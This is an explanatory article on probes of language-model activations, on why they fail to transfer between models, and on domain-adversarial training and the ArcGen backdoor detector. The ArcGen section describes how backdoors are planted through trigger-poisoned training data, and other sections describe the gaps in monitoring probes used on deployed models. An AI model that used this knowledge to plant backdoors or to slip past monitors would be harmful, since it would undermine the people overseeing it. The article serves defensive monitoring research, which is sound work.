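# Architecture-agnostic probes: reading internal representations across different models

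## What a probe is and why it reads only one model

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal numbers that a neural network computes while it processes an input. Researchers use probes to test whether a language model's internal state contains particular information, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is correct. Some companies also use them to monitor models that the public uses. A probe normally works only on the network whose internal numbers it was trained on. An architecture-agnostic probe is a single classifier meant to work on several models, even if they differ in size and design. Some methods train the probe's input features against an adversary trained to tell the models apart. Others give each model a small translating layer, describe every input by its distance to a shared set of examples, or fit a map from one model's internal space to another's.

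### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. In nearly all current models, each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so each token has a running sum that continues through the stack. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and most probes take their input from it. The number of entries in the vector is the model's width. The models in Bakker and Louizos (2026), *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, have widths from 2,048 (Qwen2.5-3B) to 4,096 (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B).

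A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along that direction. The logistic sigmoid then turns the score into a probability. To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the model, store the activations at a chosen layer and fit w and b, usually by logistic regression. This training does not change the language model.

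*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to estimate the probability that each token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. This monitoring takes little extra computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

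The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (sometimes written AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two harmful requests the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful request at 0.9 scores above all three harmless ones, and the one at 0.4 scores above two. The probe therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. A value well below 50% means that the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

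AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the constant b doesn't affect it. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at a strict threshold. Obeso and colleagues' best detectors had an AUROC of about 0.9 on long answers, but caught only about 70% of invented entities at a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of genuine ones.

### Width, depth and basis

Detectors that use only a model's text work on any model, including closed ones. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, notes that detectors using internal signals often depend on one architecture, one layer or one checkpoint. The reasons become clear when we apply a probe that works on one model (the source model) to another (the target model) without changing the probe's weights.

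A probe cannot be applied to a model whose activations have a different width. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, but an activation of Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 entries, so the dot product w·h is undefined.

Models differ in their number of layers, so it is unclear which layer of the target corresponds to the one the probe came from. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, Llama-3-8B has 32 and Gemma-2-9B has 42. A common remedy is to match layers by relative depth. Four fifths of the way up, for example, is layer 22, 25 or 33 in these models, counting from zero. But layers at the same relative depth may not serve the same function. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, found the most informative layer anywhere from 18% to 86% of the way up, depending on the model and the task.

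Two models with the same width and depth can still use different bases, so entry 17 of an activation vector in one model has nothing to do with entry 17 in the other. Suppose we rotate every vector in a model's residual stream by the same matrix R and adjust the weights that read from and write to the stream to compensate. Apart from some details of normalisation, the model's output stays the same for every input, but a concept that lay along w now lies along Rw. Since (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h for any activation vector h, a probe with weights Rw works exactly as well as the old probe did before the rotation, while the old weights now point in the wrong direction. Training starts from random weights, and little in it favours one rotation over another, so two models that behave alike can store the same concept along unrelated directions.

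Suppose model A has a two-dimensional representation in which a concept lies along (1,0). The first coordinate is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, while the second varies for unrelated reasons.

| Example | Activation in model A | Score with w = (1,0) | Activation in model B | Score with w = (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | (1, 0.5) | 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| Concept present | (1, −0.5) | 1 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 |
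| Concept absent | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 |
| Concept absent | (−1, −0.5) | −1 | (−0.5, −1) | −0.5 |

A probe with w = (1,0) and b = 0 perfectly separates model A's positive and negative examples. Model B holds the same information along (0,1), so the same probe returns only the unrelated coordinate. It ranks one of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, ranks one incorrectly and ties on the other two. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 50%. Model B still contains the information, since a probe with w = (0,1) would score 100%.

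In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction taken from an unrelated model will usually be almost perpendicular to the one needed. For example, the cosine of the angle between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 1/64. Individual results can still differ from 50%, because real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a borrowed direction may pick up something that happens to correlate with the label, positively or negatively.

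### Two tests of raw transfer

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether detectors transfer between models in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*. They trained linear detectors on Llama-2-7B and on Goat-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2, to predict whether a model was about to contradict either the context in its prompt or a fact it could otherwise recall. They then tested each model's detectors on the other model. These detectors did better than chance, but far worse than same-model probes, which are trained and tested on a single model. Simhi and colleagues called cross-model generalisation "limited".

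This was an easy case, because a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's width and depth and much of its basis. But Simhi and colleagues built a separate set of examples for each model from that model's own errors, so part of the drop may come from the change of examples. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used the same prompts for every model and found that probes for harmful requests lost little performance on a model's direct descendants.

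Bakker and Louizos tested two models with separate origins, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. These were the only two of their six models with the same width (4,096) and number of layers (32), so a probe for one runs on the other without adjustment. They used multiple-choice trivia from three question sets (TruthfulQA, SciQ and MMLU), each in a two-option and a four-option version. They recorded the layer 25 activation at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. One kind of probe predicted which option the model would choose, and another predicted which option was correct.

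The 24 results, from six data sets, two kinds of probe and two directions of transfer, average 48.0% AUROC. Same-model probes averaged 96.6%, though that mean covers all six models in the pool, not just this pair. Results were similar on a safety task, where probes that predicted whether a completion was unsafe averaged 49.7% when moved between the two models.

The individual trivia results range from 19.6% to 69.5%. Both extremes come from Llama probes applied to Mistral on the two-option SciQ questions, the lower for the correct option and the higher for the chosen option. The six models answered about 96% of these questions correctly on average, so the two labels should almost always match. The large gap between the probes' results therefore suggests that the borrowed directions were close to arbitrary. The higher result is also poor evidence of partial success because its standard error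 is 17 points over three runs. Flipping the sign of the lower-scoring probe would raise its result to about 80%, but knowing to flip it requires labelled examples from Mistral, which transfer is meant to make unnecessary.

A constant offset between the two models would not explain the failure either. If Mistral's activations were Llama's plus a fixed vector c, every score of a two-way probe would shift by the same amount, w·c, and the ranking would not change. A difference in basis is the more likely cause. In support of this, the trivia average for the same pair rose to 94.0% when Bakker and Louizos described each input by its distance to shared reference examples. They tested raw transfer on only one pair, at one layer, so the result does not prove that every pair of unrelated models would fail, but it does show that equal width and depth are not enough for a probe to transfer.

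### What "cross-model" can mean

Papers on probes use "cross-model" for procedures that have little in common, and a good result for one is almost no evidence that another works.

When a probe is called architecture-agnostic, the claim is often that its training recipe works on several models. Obeso and colleagues used the same method to train detectors for five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and got similar accuracy on all of them. Each detector had its own weights, fitted to its own model's activations.

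A detector built on one model can also score text that another model wrote, if the first model reads that text. The same study ran the answers of the other four models through the detector's own model and scored the resulting activations. AUROC was typically within 2 to 4 points of the same-model figure. These detectors also included LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model's own weights. The detector scored only activations from its own model, so this method requires an extra pass of the text through that model.

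Singh and colleagues built a system on this principle. Seven open models, from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, each read a source document and an answer. A classifier then used the reader's internal signals and some measures of the text itself to judge whether the answer was faithful to the source. On RAGTruth, a benchmark with answers from six generators including GPT-4, the best AUROC for each reader fell between 81% and 84%. An earlier method that needs access to the generator's internals reached about 73%. Each reader needed its own classifier, since even the number of input features varied, from 491 for Gemma-2-2B to 2,135 for Llama-3-8B.

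*Grounding Probes* (2026) states that its detectors do not depend on the generator, but that each one depends on one observer model, one layer and one numeric precision. The authors did not test transfer between observers, and they expect it to fail because the observers' representation spaces are unaligned. An observer is also limited by its own knowledge. Obeso and colleagues found that all their detectors did worse on text from larger models, and suggest that a smaller model may lack the knowledge to check what a larger one has written. An observer also cannot recover anything that the generator computed but did not put into words.

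In frozen transfer, the more demanding procedure, the probe keeps its weights while the activations come from a different model. An architecture-agnostic probe has to work under frozen transfer or something close to it, since some methods allow a small trained component for each new model. The Llama–Mistral figures are the results of frozen transfer without any adjustment for the models' different bases.

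### The cost of starting again

If a probe cannot transfer between models, its owner has to build another for each new model. Bakker and Louizos list the steps as collecting labelled activations, selecting a layer, fitting the probe and validating it. Fitting takes little compute. For the detectors in *Grounding Probes*, extracting the activations of a new observer takes under an hour on one A100 (a data-centre graphics processor), plus a search over layers if the model family is unfamiliar.

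Labels can cost far more, depending on what they describe. Obeso and colleagues had a frontier model check every named entity against the web, which they call expensive. But their labels describe the text, so they can be reused with any model the text is run through. A detector for Mistral-Small-24B trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers came within 2 AUROC points of one trained on Mistral's own. For properties of this kind, retraining on existing labels is a serious alternative to frozen transfer.

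Labels about a model's own behaviour do not carry over in this way. Whether a model will solve a given maths problem or produce an unsafe reply to a given prompt depends on the model, so someone has to run it and grade the results. Frozen transfer is more useful here. It would also help a developer who can train a probe on an open model but has no access to the private data, or to the target model, on which somebody else will use it.

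Validation is the other large part of the work. Kramár and colleagues tracked nine separate error rates for one probe on one subject, including false alarms on long harmless inputs and missed attacks spread over several turns. They found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. Reusing a probe could save some of this work, but probably not all of it. A reused probe returns a score for every input, even if the score is meaningless, and checking whether it means anything takes at least a few labelled examples from the target model.

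## Gradient reversal: the domain-adversarial network of 2015

A probe that fails on a second model relies on directions that have meaning only in the first model's space. If an encoder could make activations look the same whichever model they came from, one set of probe weights would work for every model. Domain-adversarial training is a way to build such an encoder. The researchers who developed it worked mainly on images, where a similar problem arises. For example, a developer may have half a million labelled, computer-rendered digits but only unlabelled photographs of the house numbers that the classifier has to read. Each collection of images is a domain. Unsupervised domain adaptation is the task of fitting a classifier to the unlabelled domain (the target) using labels only from the other (the source).

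Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced gradient reversal in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, a preprint that became a conference paper in 2015. Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014) pursued the same idea in parallel in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*. The two groups then combined their work in a longer paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015). They reasoned that a classifier should carry over to the target domain if the features it uses don't reveal which domain an input came from. An older bound on the target error supports this, provided that some single classifier can do well on both domains.

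### The objective

The network has three parts. The encoder turns an input into a vector of features. The label classifier uses these features to predict the label, such as which digit an image shows. The discriminator uses the same features to predict which domain the input came from.

Each of the two classifiers has a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct answer, averaged over examples. The label loss uses only source examples, since only they have labels. The domain loss uses both domains, because we always know which collection an image belongs to. Training looks for a balance point of

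E = label loss − λ × domain loss

The encoder and the label classifier minimise E, while the discriminator maximises it. Because the domain loss enters E with a minus sign, the discriminator's updates lower that loss and the encoder's updates raise it. The number λ sets how strongly the domain loss affects the encoder. When λ = 0, this reduces to ordinary training on the source.

If both domains produce the same distribution of features, the discriminator can do no better than guess. With two equally common domains, its loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss can briefly go higher when the encoder has shifted the features so that the discriminator is usually wrong. The features still reveal the domain in that case, because reversing the discriminator's answers would make them usually right. The discriminator therefore has to keep training for as long as the encoder does.

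### The reversal layer

Neural networks usually train by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss for a given weight is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Each step subtracts the gradient, times a small learning rate μ, from the weight. Backpropagation computes these gradients from the loss backwards, one layer at a time. For the objective above, the updates are:

encoder weight: subtract μ × (label gradient − λ × domain gradient)

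label classifier weight: subtract μ × label gradient

discriminator weight: subtract μ × domain gradient

The minus sign in the first line is the only difference from ordinary training. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn to reduce the discriminator's loss, and the features of the two domains would move further apart.

Ganin and Lempitsky obtained the minus sign by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The discriminator comes after the layer, so its weights receive the normal gradient, while the encoder receives the reversed one. With this layer, which has no weights of its own, a standard training program can minimise the plain sum of the two losses in a single pass. In the longer paper, the layer multiplies by −1 and λ is applied outside it, which gives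 the encoder the same update.

Suppose an encoder weight has a label gradient of 0.4 and a domain gradient of 0.3, and the learning rate is 0.1. Lowering the weight would improve the label prediction but also make the domain easier to recognise.

| Setting | Combined gradient | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary (λ = 0) | 0.4 | −0.04 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 | −0.025 |
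| λ = 1 | 0.4 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.1 | −0.01 |
| λ = 2 | 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.2 | +0.02 |
| λ = 0.5, sign not reversed | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 | −0.055 |

At λ = 0.5, the weight still moves in the direction that improves label prediction, but less than it would without the adversary. At λ = 2, it moves the other way, which helps hide the domain but worsens label prediction. If the domain gradient were −0.3 instead, lowering the weight would help with both, and the step at λ = 0.5 would be −0.055.

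### Why λ starts at zero

At the start of training the discriminator's weights are random, so its gradient says little about how the domains differ. Pushing the encoder along that gradient would add noise at the moment when the encoder has yet to find any useful features. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ from 0 towards 1 according to

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. The curve climbs early and then flattens. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 by the halfway point. The λ of 0.5 in the example above would occur about 11% of the way through.

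Ganin and colleagues applied the schedule only to the encoder. They trained the discriminator with a fixed factor of 1 so that it learned as fast as the label classifier. Otherwise a small λ would also have slowed the discriminator, and it would still have distinguished the domains poorly when λ became large enough for its gradient to affect the encoder. They used the constant 10 in all their image classification experiments and did not tune it, so nothing suggests it is the best choice for other data.

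### Results on images

Ganin and colleagues tested the method on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class. They made the target domain by rotating the same shapes by 35° and removing the labels. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the source classes but misclassified part of the target. With the adversary, the same network classified both domains perfectly. Rotation is also the suspected cause of failed transfer between language models, but a 35° rotation is mild, because a direction and its rotated copy still have a cosine of 0.82. Directions from two unrelated models have a cosine of nearly 0.

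The main experiments used images of digits and traffic signs. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M blends these digits with patches of colour photographs. SVHN contains house numbers from Street View, and GTSRB contains photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. Each training batch held 128 images, half labelled source images and half unlabelled target images. Ganin and colleagues compared their network with one trained only on the source and with one trained on labelled target images, which served as an upper bound. They also tested subspace alignment, an older, non-adversarial method that fits a map between the main axes of variation in the two domains' features.

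| Source → target | Source only | Subspace alignment | Adversarial | Trained on target | Share of gap closed by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 56.9% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 86.7% | 86.4% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 59.3% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 79.0% | 81.7% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |

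The last column is the adversarial network's gain over the source-only network, divided by the gap between the source-only network and the ceiling. The paper gives 52.9% for MNIST-M, but its accuracies work out to 55.8%. The adversarial network beat subspace alignment on all four pairs, even though Ganin and colleagues chose the older method's main setting to maximise its accuracy on the target test set.

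The size of these gains is less certain than the table suggests. The 2014 preprint gives different accuracies for the same four pairs. The gain from SVHN to MNIST rose from 12 points in the preprint to 19 in the later version, while the gain for the traffic signs fell from 15 points to 10. Neither version gives a margin of error for these pairs.

The method failed to adapt from MNIST to SVHN. A network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits classified about 25% of SVHN's house numbers correctly, compared with roughly 10% for random guessing, and neither the adversary nor subspace alignment improved its accuracy. Ganin and colleagues point to the features before adaptation. Images from the two domains formed clearly separate groups in a network trained on MNIST, but were already fairly well mixed in one trained on SVHN, the more varied collection.

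If this explanation is right, the adversary works best when the source-trained features already overlap with the target's, and it may help little when they don't. This is a bad sign for probes. Those that Bakker and Louizos moved between Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, which is a worse starting point than the transfer from MNIST to SVHN had.

### Smaller gains on text

Ganin and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one product type (books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen goods) and tested them on another. Across the twelve pairs, accuracy averaged 76.3% with the adversary and 76.1% for the same network without it. Accuracy was higher with the adversary on nine pairs, lower on two and equal on one.

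To check whether the adversary had made the domains harder to tell apart in these experiments, Ganin and colleagues trained a new linear classifier to recognise the domain from the finished features. They converted its error rate ε into a distance, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect recognition. The distance was lower with the adversary than without it, but accuracy barely improved.

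Another comparison in the paper gives clearer evidence that features can transfer well while still revealing their domain. An existing method, the marginalised stacked denoising autoencoder, learns features by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies. These features made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw word counts did, yet they raised the ordinary network's average accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%. Adding the adversary raised it to 81.3%.

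Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, tested gradient reversal on DistilBERT, a small, six-layer pretrained language model. He trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out, so his experiment is the closest template here for a test across models. Training used no labels from the left-out domain, but the discriminator did see its texts.

For product reviews, mean accuracy was 89.5% without the adversary, 89.3% with it on the last layer and 89.6% with it on the third. For detecting rumours in tweets about five news events, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 62.3 without the adversary to 61.4 with it on the last layer and 61.7 with it on the third. Averaging the predictions of a shared network and a separate network for each domain did better on both tasks, scoring 89.9% and 64.1. Wright found that the adversary made the features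 more alike across domains, but that this did not always help on the left-out domain.

These results don't show what would happen with probes. DistilBERT processes every domain with the same weights, so its features share one basis from the start and the adversary has little to correct. The mismatch between language models is much larger, so the adversary could help more, but its task would also be harder than in any of these experiments.

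### The same method with models as domains

We can adapt the method to probes by treating each language model as a domain. ArcGen, a detector of backdoored networks, trains a discriminator on architecture, but the steps below combine the parts already described. None of the papers above tested this combination.

1. Collect activations. Choose several source models, say five, and run the same labelled texts through each. Store one activation per text, either at the same relative depth in every model or at the layer where a same-model probe does best. If the labels describe a model's behaviour, each model needs its own. If the models had different texts or different shares of positive examples, the discriminator could recognise a model by its topics or by how often the label occurs, and the encoder would then have to suppress useful information. It also makes sense to subtract each model's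 mean activation and bring all models to a common scale, so that the discriminator can't identify a model by the size of its numbers alone.

2. Give each model an adapter. The original encoder took images of one format, but activations differ in width. The simplest adapter is a matrix that maps a model's activation h to a shared vector z. With 256 shared features, the adapter for Qwen2.5-3B (width 2,048) has 524,288 weights and the one for Llama-3.1-8B (width 4,096) has twice as many. A few thousand texts are not much data for so many weights, so overfitting is a real danger. Further layers, common to all models, can follow the adapters. The adapters and these common layers together form the encoder.

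3. Attach the two classifiers. The probe computes w·z + b from the shared features, with the same w and b for every model. The discriminator reads the same features through a reversal layer and has one output for each model. With five equally common models, guessing gives it an accuracy of 20% and a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61. Ganin and colleagues mostly used discriminators with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, but called this choice arbitrary.

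4. Train everything together. Each batch should contain equally many activations from every model. The total loss is the label loss plus the domain loss, and λ follows the schedule above. The programmer must not put a minus sign in front of the domain loss as well. The two reversals would cancel for the encoder, and the discriminator would train towards wrong answers. Training may also be unstable. *Adversarial Deep Averaging Networks for Cross-Lingual Sentiment Classification* (2016) found a version with gradient reversal less stable and less accurate than its main method, and used extra discriminator steps between encoder updates to keep the two in step.

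5. Leave one model out. Train on four models' labels, test on the fifth, and repeat until every model has been the fifth. Each result needs two others beside it, one from a same-model probe and one from the same adapters and probe trained at λ = 0. Without the run at λ = 0, we can't tell whether the adversary contributed anything or the adapters did all the work.

Settings such as the final value of λ are hard to choose when the target has no labels. In their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They trained a classifier as usual and used it to label the target examples. Then they trained a second classifier in the opposite direction, from the target with these guessed labels to the source, and measured its error on held-out source examples. They chose the settings with the lowest error. For large networks, Ganin and Lempitsky suggest looking for a low label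 error on the source together with a high discriminator error. Both checks work without target labels, but neither measures accuracy on the target, so a wrong match between the models' features could go undetected.

### Targets seen and never seen

Step 5 does not define what "leaving out" a model means. Ganin and Lempitsky train on unlabelled examples from the target domain, without its labels. For probes, this requires running texts through the left-out model and storing its activations. An adapter for that model can then be trained on the domain loss.

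But this adapter gets less guidance than the encoder did in the image experiments. The encoder used the same weights for source and target images, so the source labels also shaped how it processed the target images. A target model's adapter has its own weights, which never receive a label gradient. In the worked example, its weight would have a label gradient of 0 and a domain gradient of 0.3. At λ = 0.5, it would move by +0.015, driven only by the domain gradient, which pushes the target's features to resemble those of the other models. Many adapters can produce the right overall distribution, including some that put one model's positives where the others have their negatives.

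A few labels from the target could rule out such matches. Ganin and colleagues tried something similar with traffic signs, adding 430 labelled photographs (ten for each kind of sign) to 100,000 synthetic images and about 31,000 unlabelled photographs. The error was lowest when they used all three, though they describe this as a first indication that needs a thorough test.

A model that wasn't used in training is a harder case because it has no adapter to turn its activations into the 256 features that the probe reads. By contrast, an image classifier can at least run on pictures from an unknown domain, since they have the same format as its training pictures. The discriminator's inability to distinguish the source models also isn't evidence about a model whose activations it never received.

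The owner of the probe can fit an adapter for the new model afterwards and keep everything else frozen. Adversarial training would need only unlabelled activations. If a source model has processed the same texts, the adapter could instead learn to reproduce that model's features for each text, which also removes doubt about which examples correspond. Either way, the new model has to process some texts before the probe can read it, so the result should be grouped with those for targets whose activations were available. A report of a leave-one-model-out test should make clear whether activations from the held-out model were available.

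Another option is to avoid adapters by describing activations in terms that don't depend on a particular model's coordinates. Deng, Fang and Pang (2026), in *CHORD*, train hallucination detectors on some language models and use them on unseen ones. They turn a model's activations into a graph of relations between layers, tokens and features, then train a detector on these graphs with meta-learning, used here to find signals that carry over to new models. They report that their method outperforms representative earlier detectors on unseen models.

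## ArcGen: an architecture discriminator for detecting backdoored networks

ArcGen uses gradient reversal with a network's architecture as the domain. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) developed it in *ARCGEN* to check image classifiers for hidden backdoors. Its only input is the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the possible classes, so it avoids the mismatch of widths and bases that a probe of internal features faces.

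### Detecting a backdoor from outputs

A network with a backdoor works normally on ordinary inputs but misclassifies inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels. An attacker usually creates the backdoor by adding images with the trigger to the training data and labelling them with a class they choose. Testing the network on ordinary images won't expose the backdoor. The traffic-sign classifiers that Yang and colleagues inspected classified about 95% of clean images correctly with or without a backdoor, yet the triggers worked 99.6% of the time.

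Two earlier detectors, MNTD and ULPs, learn to recognise backdoored networks from example networks. The defender collects a few hundred, some with backdoors and some without, and runs the same small set of query images through each. Each network's class probabilities for all the queries form one vector. With ten queries and 43 kinds of traffic sign, for instance, this vector would have 430 entries. A small classifier then predicts from the vector whether the network has a backdoor.

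Training adjusts the query images as well as the classifier. The defender has full access to the training networks, so gradients can pass back through them to the query pixels. To inspect a new network, the defender needs only its outputs for the finished queries.

Both detectors do much worse on architectures they were not trained on. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the output probabilities, which differ between architectures even when the networks learned from the same data and are given the same images. When they plotted the detectors' features in two dimensions, the architectures formed separate groups. A boundary between clean and backdoored networks that fits some of these groups may not fit another.

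### The alignment layers and the losses

ArcGen puts two fully connected layers, the alignment layers, between the probabilities and the classifier that makes the decision. For a network m and queries q:

p = m(q)

e = A(p)

Here p is the vector of class probabilities, A is the set of alignment layers, and e is a feature vector of the same length as p. The queries and the alignment layers together form the encoder. The backdoor classifier, which Yang and colleagues call the detector, takes e as input and has one hidden layer of 20 units.

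The target loss, L_t, is the detector's average error on the labels "clean" and "backdoored". The discriminator also reads e and assigns a probability to each architecture in the training set. Its loss is

L_ad = −average of ln(probability assigned to the true architecture)

The distribution-level alignment loss is the same quantity with the opposite sign:

L_dla = −L_ad

The encoder minimises L_t + λL_dla, which equals L_t − λL_ad, while the discriminator minimises L_ad. This is the objective from the previous section, and Yang and colleagues implement it with the same reversal layer, setting λ to 1.

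A further loss works without an adversary. The defender gives networks of different architectures the same backdoor, with the same trigger and target class, and places them in one group. The sample-level alignment loss pulls the features of each group together:

L_sla = sum over groups of the average of (1 − cos(e_k, e_l)) over all pairs k, l in the group

The term for a pair is 0 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. Unlike the distribution-level loss, the sample-level loss specifies which networks should match. Training applies it in a separate pass every five epochs (an epoch is one run through the training set).

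Yang and colleagues also set randomly chosen weights in the training networks to zero, which they call architecture randomisation. They do this to imitate a wider range of architectures, although the layers stay the same.

### Results on seen and unseen architectures

The experiments used 16,896 networks. For each of three image collections (GTSRB, MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes), the defender trained 256 clean and 256 backdoored networks in each of three architectures (a simple convolutional network, SENet18 and ResNet18). The test networks used these three architectures and three unseen ones, MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. Training included no networks with the unseen architectures, not even unlabelled ones, so this is a stricter test than the unsupervised domain adaptation of 2015.

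The two main attacks were BadNets, which pastes a patch onto the image, and Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. The defender's own backdoors used random patterns of varying size and transparency, so the detector was built without prior knowledge of either attack. The table gives mean AUROC over the three seen and the three unseen architectures, calculated from the paper's results for each architecture.

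| Images and attack | MNTD seen | MNTD unseen | ULPs seen | ULPs unseen | ArcGen seen | ArcGen unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, BadNets | 90.7% | 53.4% | 74.5% | 48.9% | 97.7% | 80.1% |
| GTSRB, Blended | 91.3% | 59.8% | 71.6% | 46.5% | 98.7% | 80.1% |
| MNIST, BadNets | 83.8% | 66.8% | 85.8% | 68.7% | 87.6% | 81.1% |
| MNIST, Blended | 94.7% | 77.9% | 82.3% | 65.1% | 95.2% | 89.1% |
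| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 69.3% | 55.9% | 63.3% | 51.3% | 92.9% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 73.7% | 52.9% | 66.8% | 49.7% | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Mean | 83.9% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 55.0% | 94.7% | 83.7% |

ArcGen scored an average of 11 points lower on unseen architectures than on seen ones, compared with drops of 23 points for MNTD and 19 for ULPs. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 42.5%" is in percentage points. It matches ArcGen's largest gain over MNTD on an unseen architecture with GTSRB, from 54.6% to 97.1% for MobileNetV2 under the Blended attack.

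One weak result is not visible in the means: on GTSRB, ArcGen scored only 61.8% and 57.0% for EfficientNetB0 under the two attacks. Yang and colleagues call this an isolated case and point out that the two earlier detectors did worse. EfficientNetB0 may also be hard for reasons other than transfer, because MM-BD, a detector that applies a fixed statistical rule to each network and learns nothing from others, scored 49.4% on it.

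Some architectures are harder than others, so comparing the seen group with the unseen group overstates or understates the effect of novelty. It is better to compare results on one architecture when it is in the training set and when it isn't. Yang and colleagues trained ArcGen and MNTD on eight combinations of architectures, six of which included MobileNetV2, using GTSRB and BadNets. MNTD averaged 84.6% on MobileNetV2 when it was in the training set and 55.7% when it wasn't, while ArcGen averaged 98.3% and 85.3%. Novelty therefore explains much of the drop on unseen architectures, and for MobileNetV2 ArcGen's drop was less than half of MNTD's (13.0 points against 28.9).

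The choice of training architectures mattered more than their number. ArcGen's AUROC on EfficientNetB0 was 48.8% and 61.8% with the two training combinations that lacked MobileNetV2, but at least 73% with all six that included it. EfficientNetB0 is built largely from a type of block that MobileNetV2 introduced, which may explain the difference. Training on MobileNetV2, SENet18 and ResNet18 gave the best result, 90.2%. Adding the simple convolutional network to these three lowered it to 73.0%. MNTD's AUROC also fell, from 68.0% to 56.4%, so the adversary is probably not the only cause.

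Yang and colleagues also tested ArcGen on vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models. They trained it on three convolutional architectures with a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On three unseen transformers, its AUROC for BadNets was between 79.6% and 88.1%, compared with 46.9% to 53.1% for MM-BD.

### What the adversary adds

Each ablation removes one part of ArcGen and uses GTSRB with the original three training architectures. The figures are averages over five runs and, as before, over three architectures.

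| Variant | BadNets seen | BadNets unseen | Blended seen | Blended unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ArcGen | 97.7% | 80.1% | 98.7% | 80.1% |
| Adversary without the sample-level loss | 97.8% | 79.5% | 98.3% | 79.3% |
| Sample-level loss without the adversary | 97.4% | 76.3% | 99.1% | 77.4% |
| Neither loss | 89.7% | 53.0% | 90.3% | 52.9% |
| Both losses, no alignment layers | 51.8% | 55.8% | 57.4% | 56.5% |

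Without either alignment loss, ArcGen did about as well as MNTD under BadNets, so the extra layers and the randomisation achieved little by themselves. Adding the adversary raised AUROC on unseen architectures by about 26 points for both attacks, a far larger gain than gradient reversal gave on product reviews. The detector was close to guessing without the adversary, although the failed adaptation from MNIST to SVHN had suggested that an adversary needs a better starting point.

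But the sample-level loss alone did nearly as well, with gains of 23 and 24 points. Adding the adversary to it gained another 3.8 points for BadNets and 2.7 for Blended. The adversary is therefore useful but largely replaceable here, provided the defender can build matching backdoors in several architectures. Without such pairs, the adversary is the only one of the two losses the defender can use.

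The adversary seems to do little harm to detection on seen architectures. Used alone, it raised AUROC on them by about 8 points. Added to the sample-level loss, it raised AUROC by 0.3 points for BadNets and lowered it by 0.4 for Blended. Yang and colleagues report no margins of error, so these small differences may be noise. They attribute the gain on seen architectures to the removal of architectural differences, which lets ArcGen focus on the backdoor. The alignment losses may also reduce overfitting, since the training set has only 1,536 networks.

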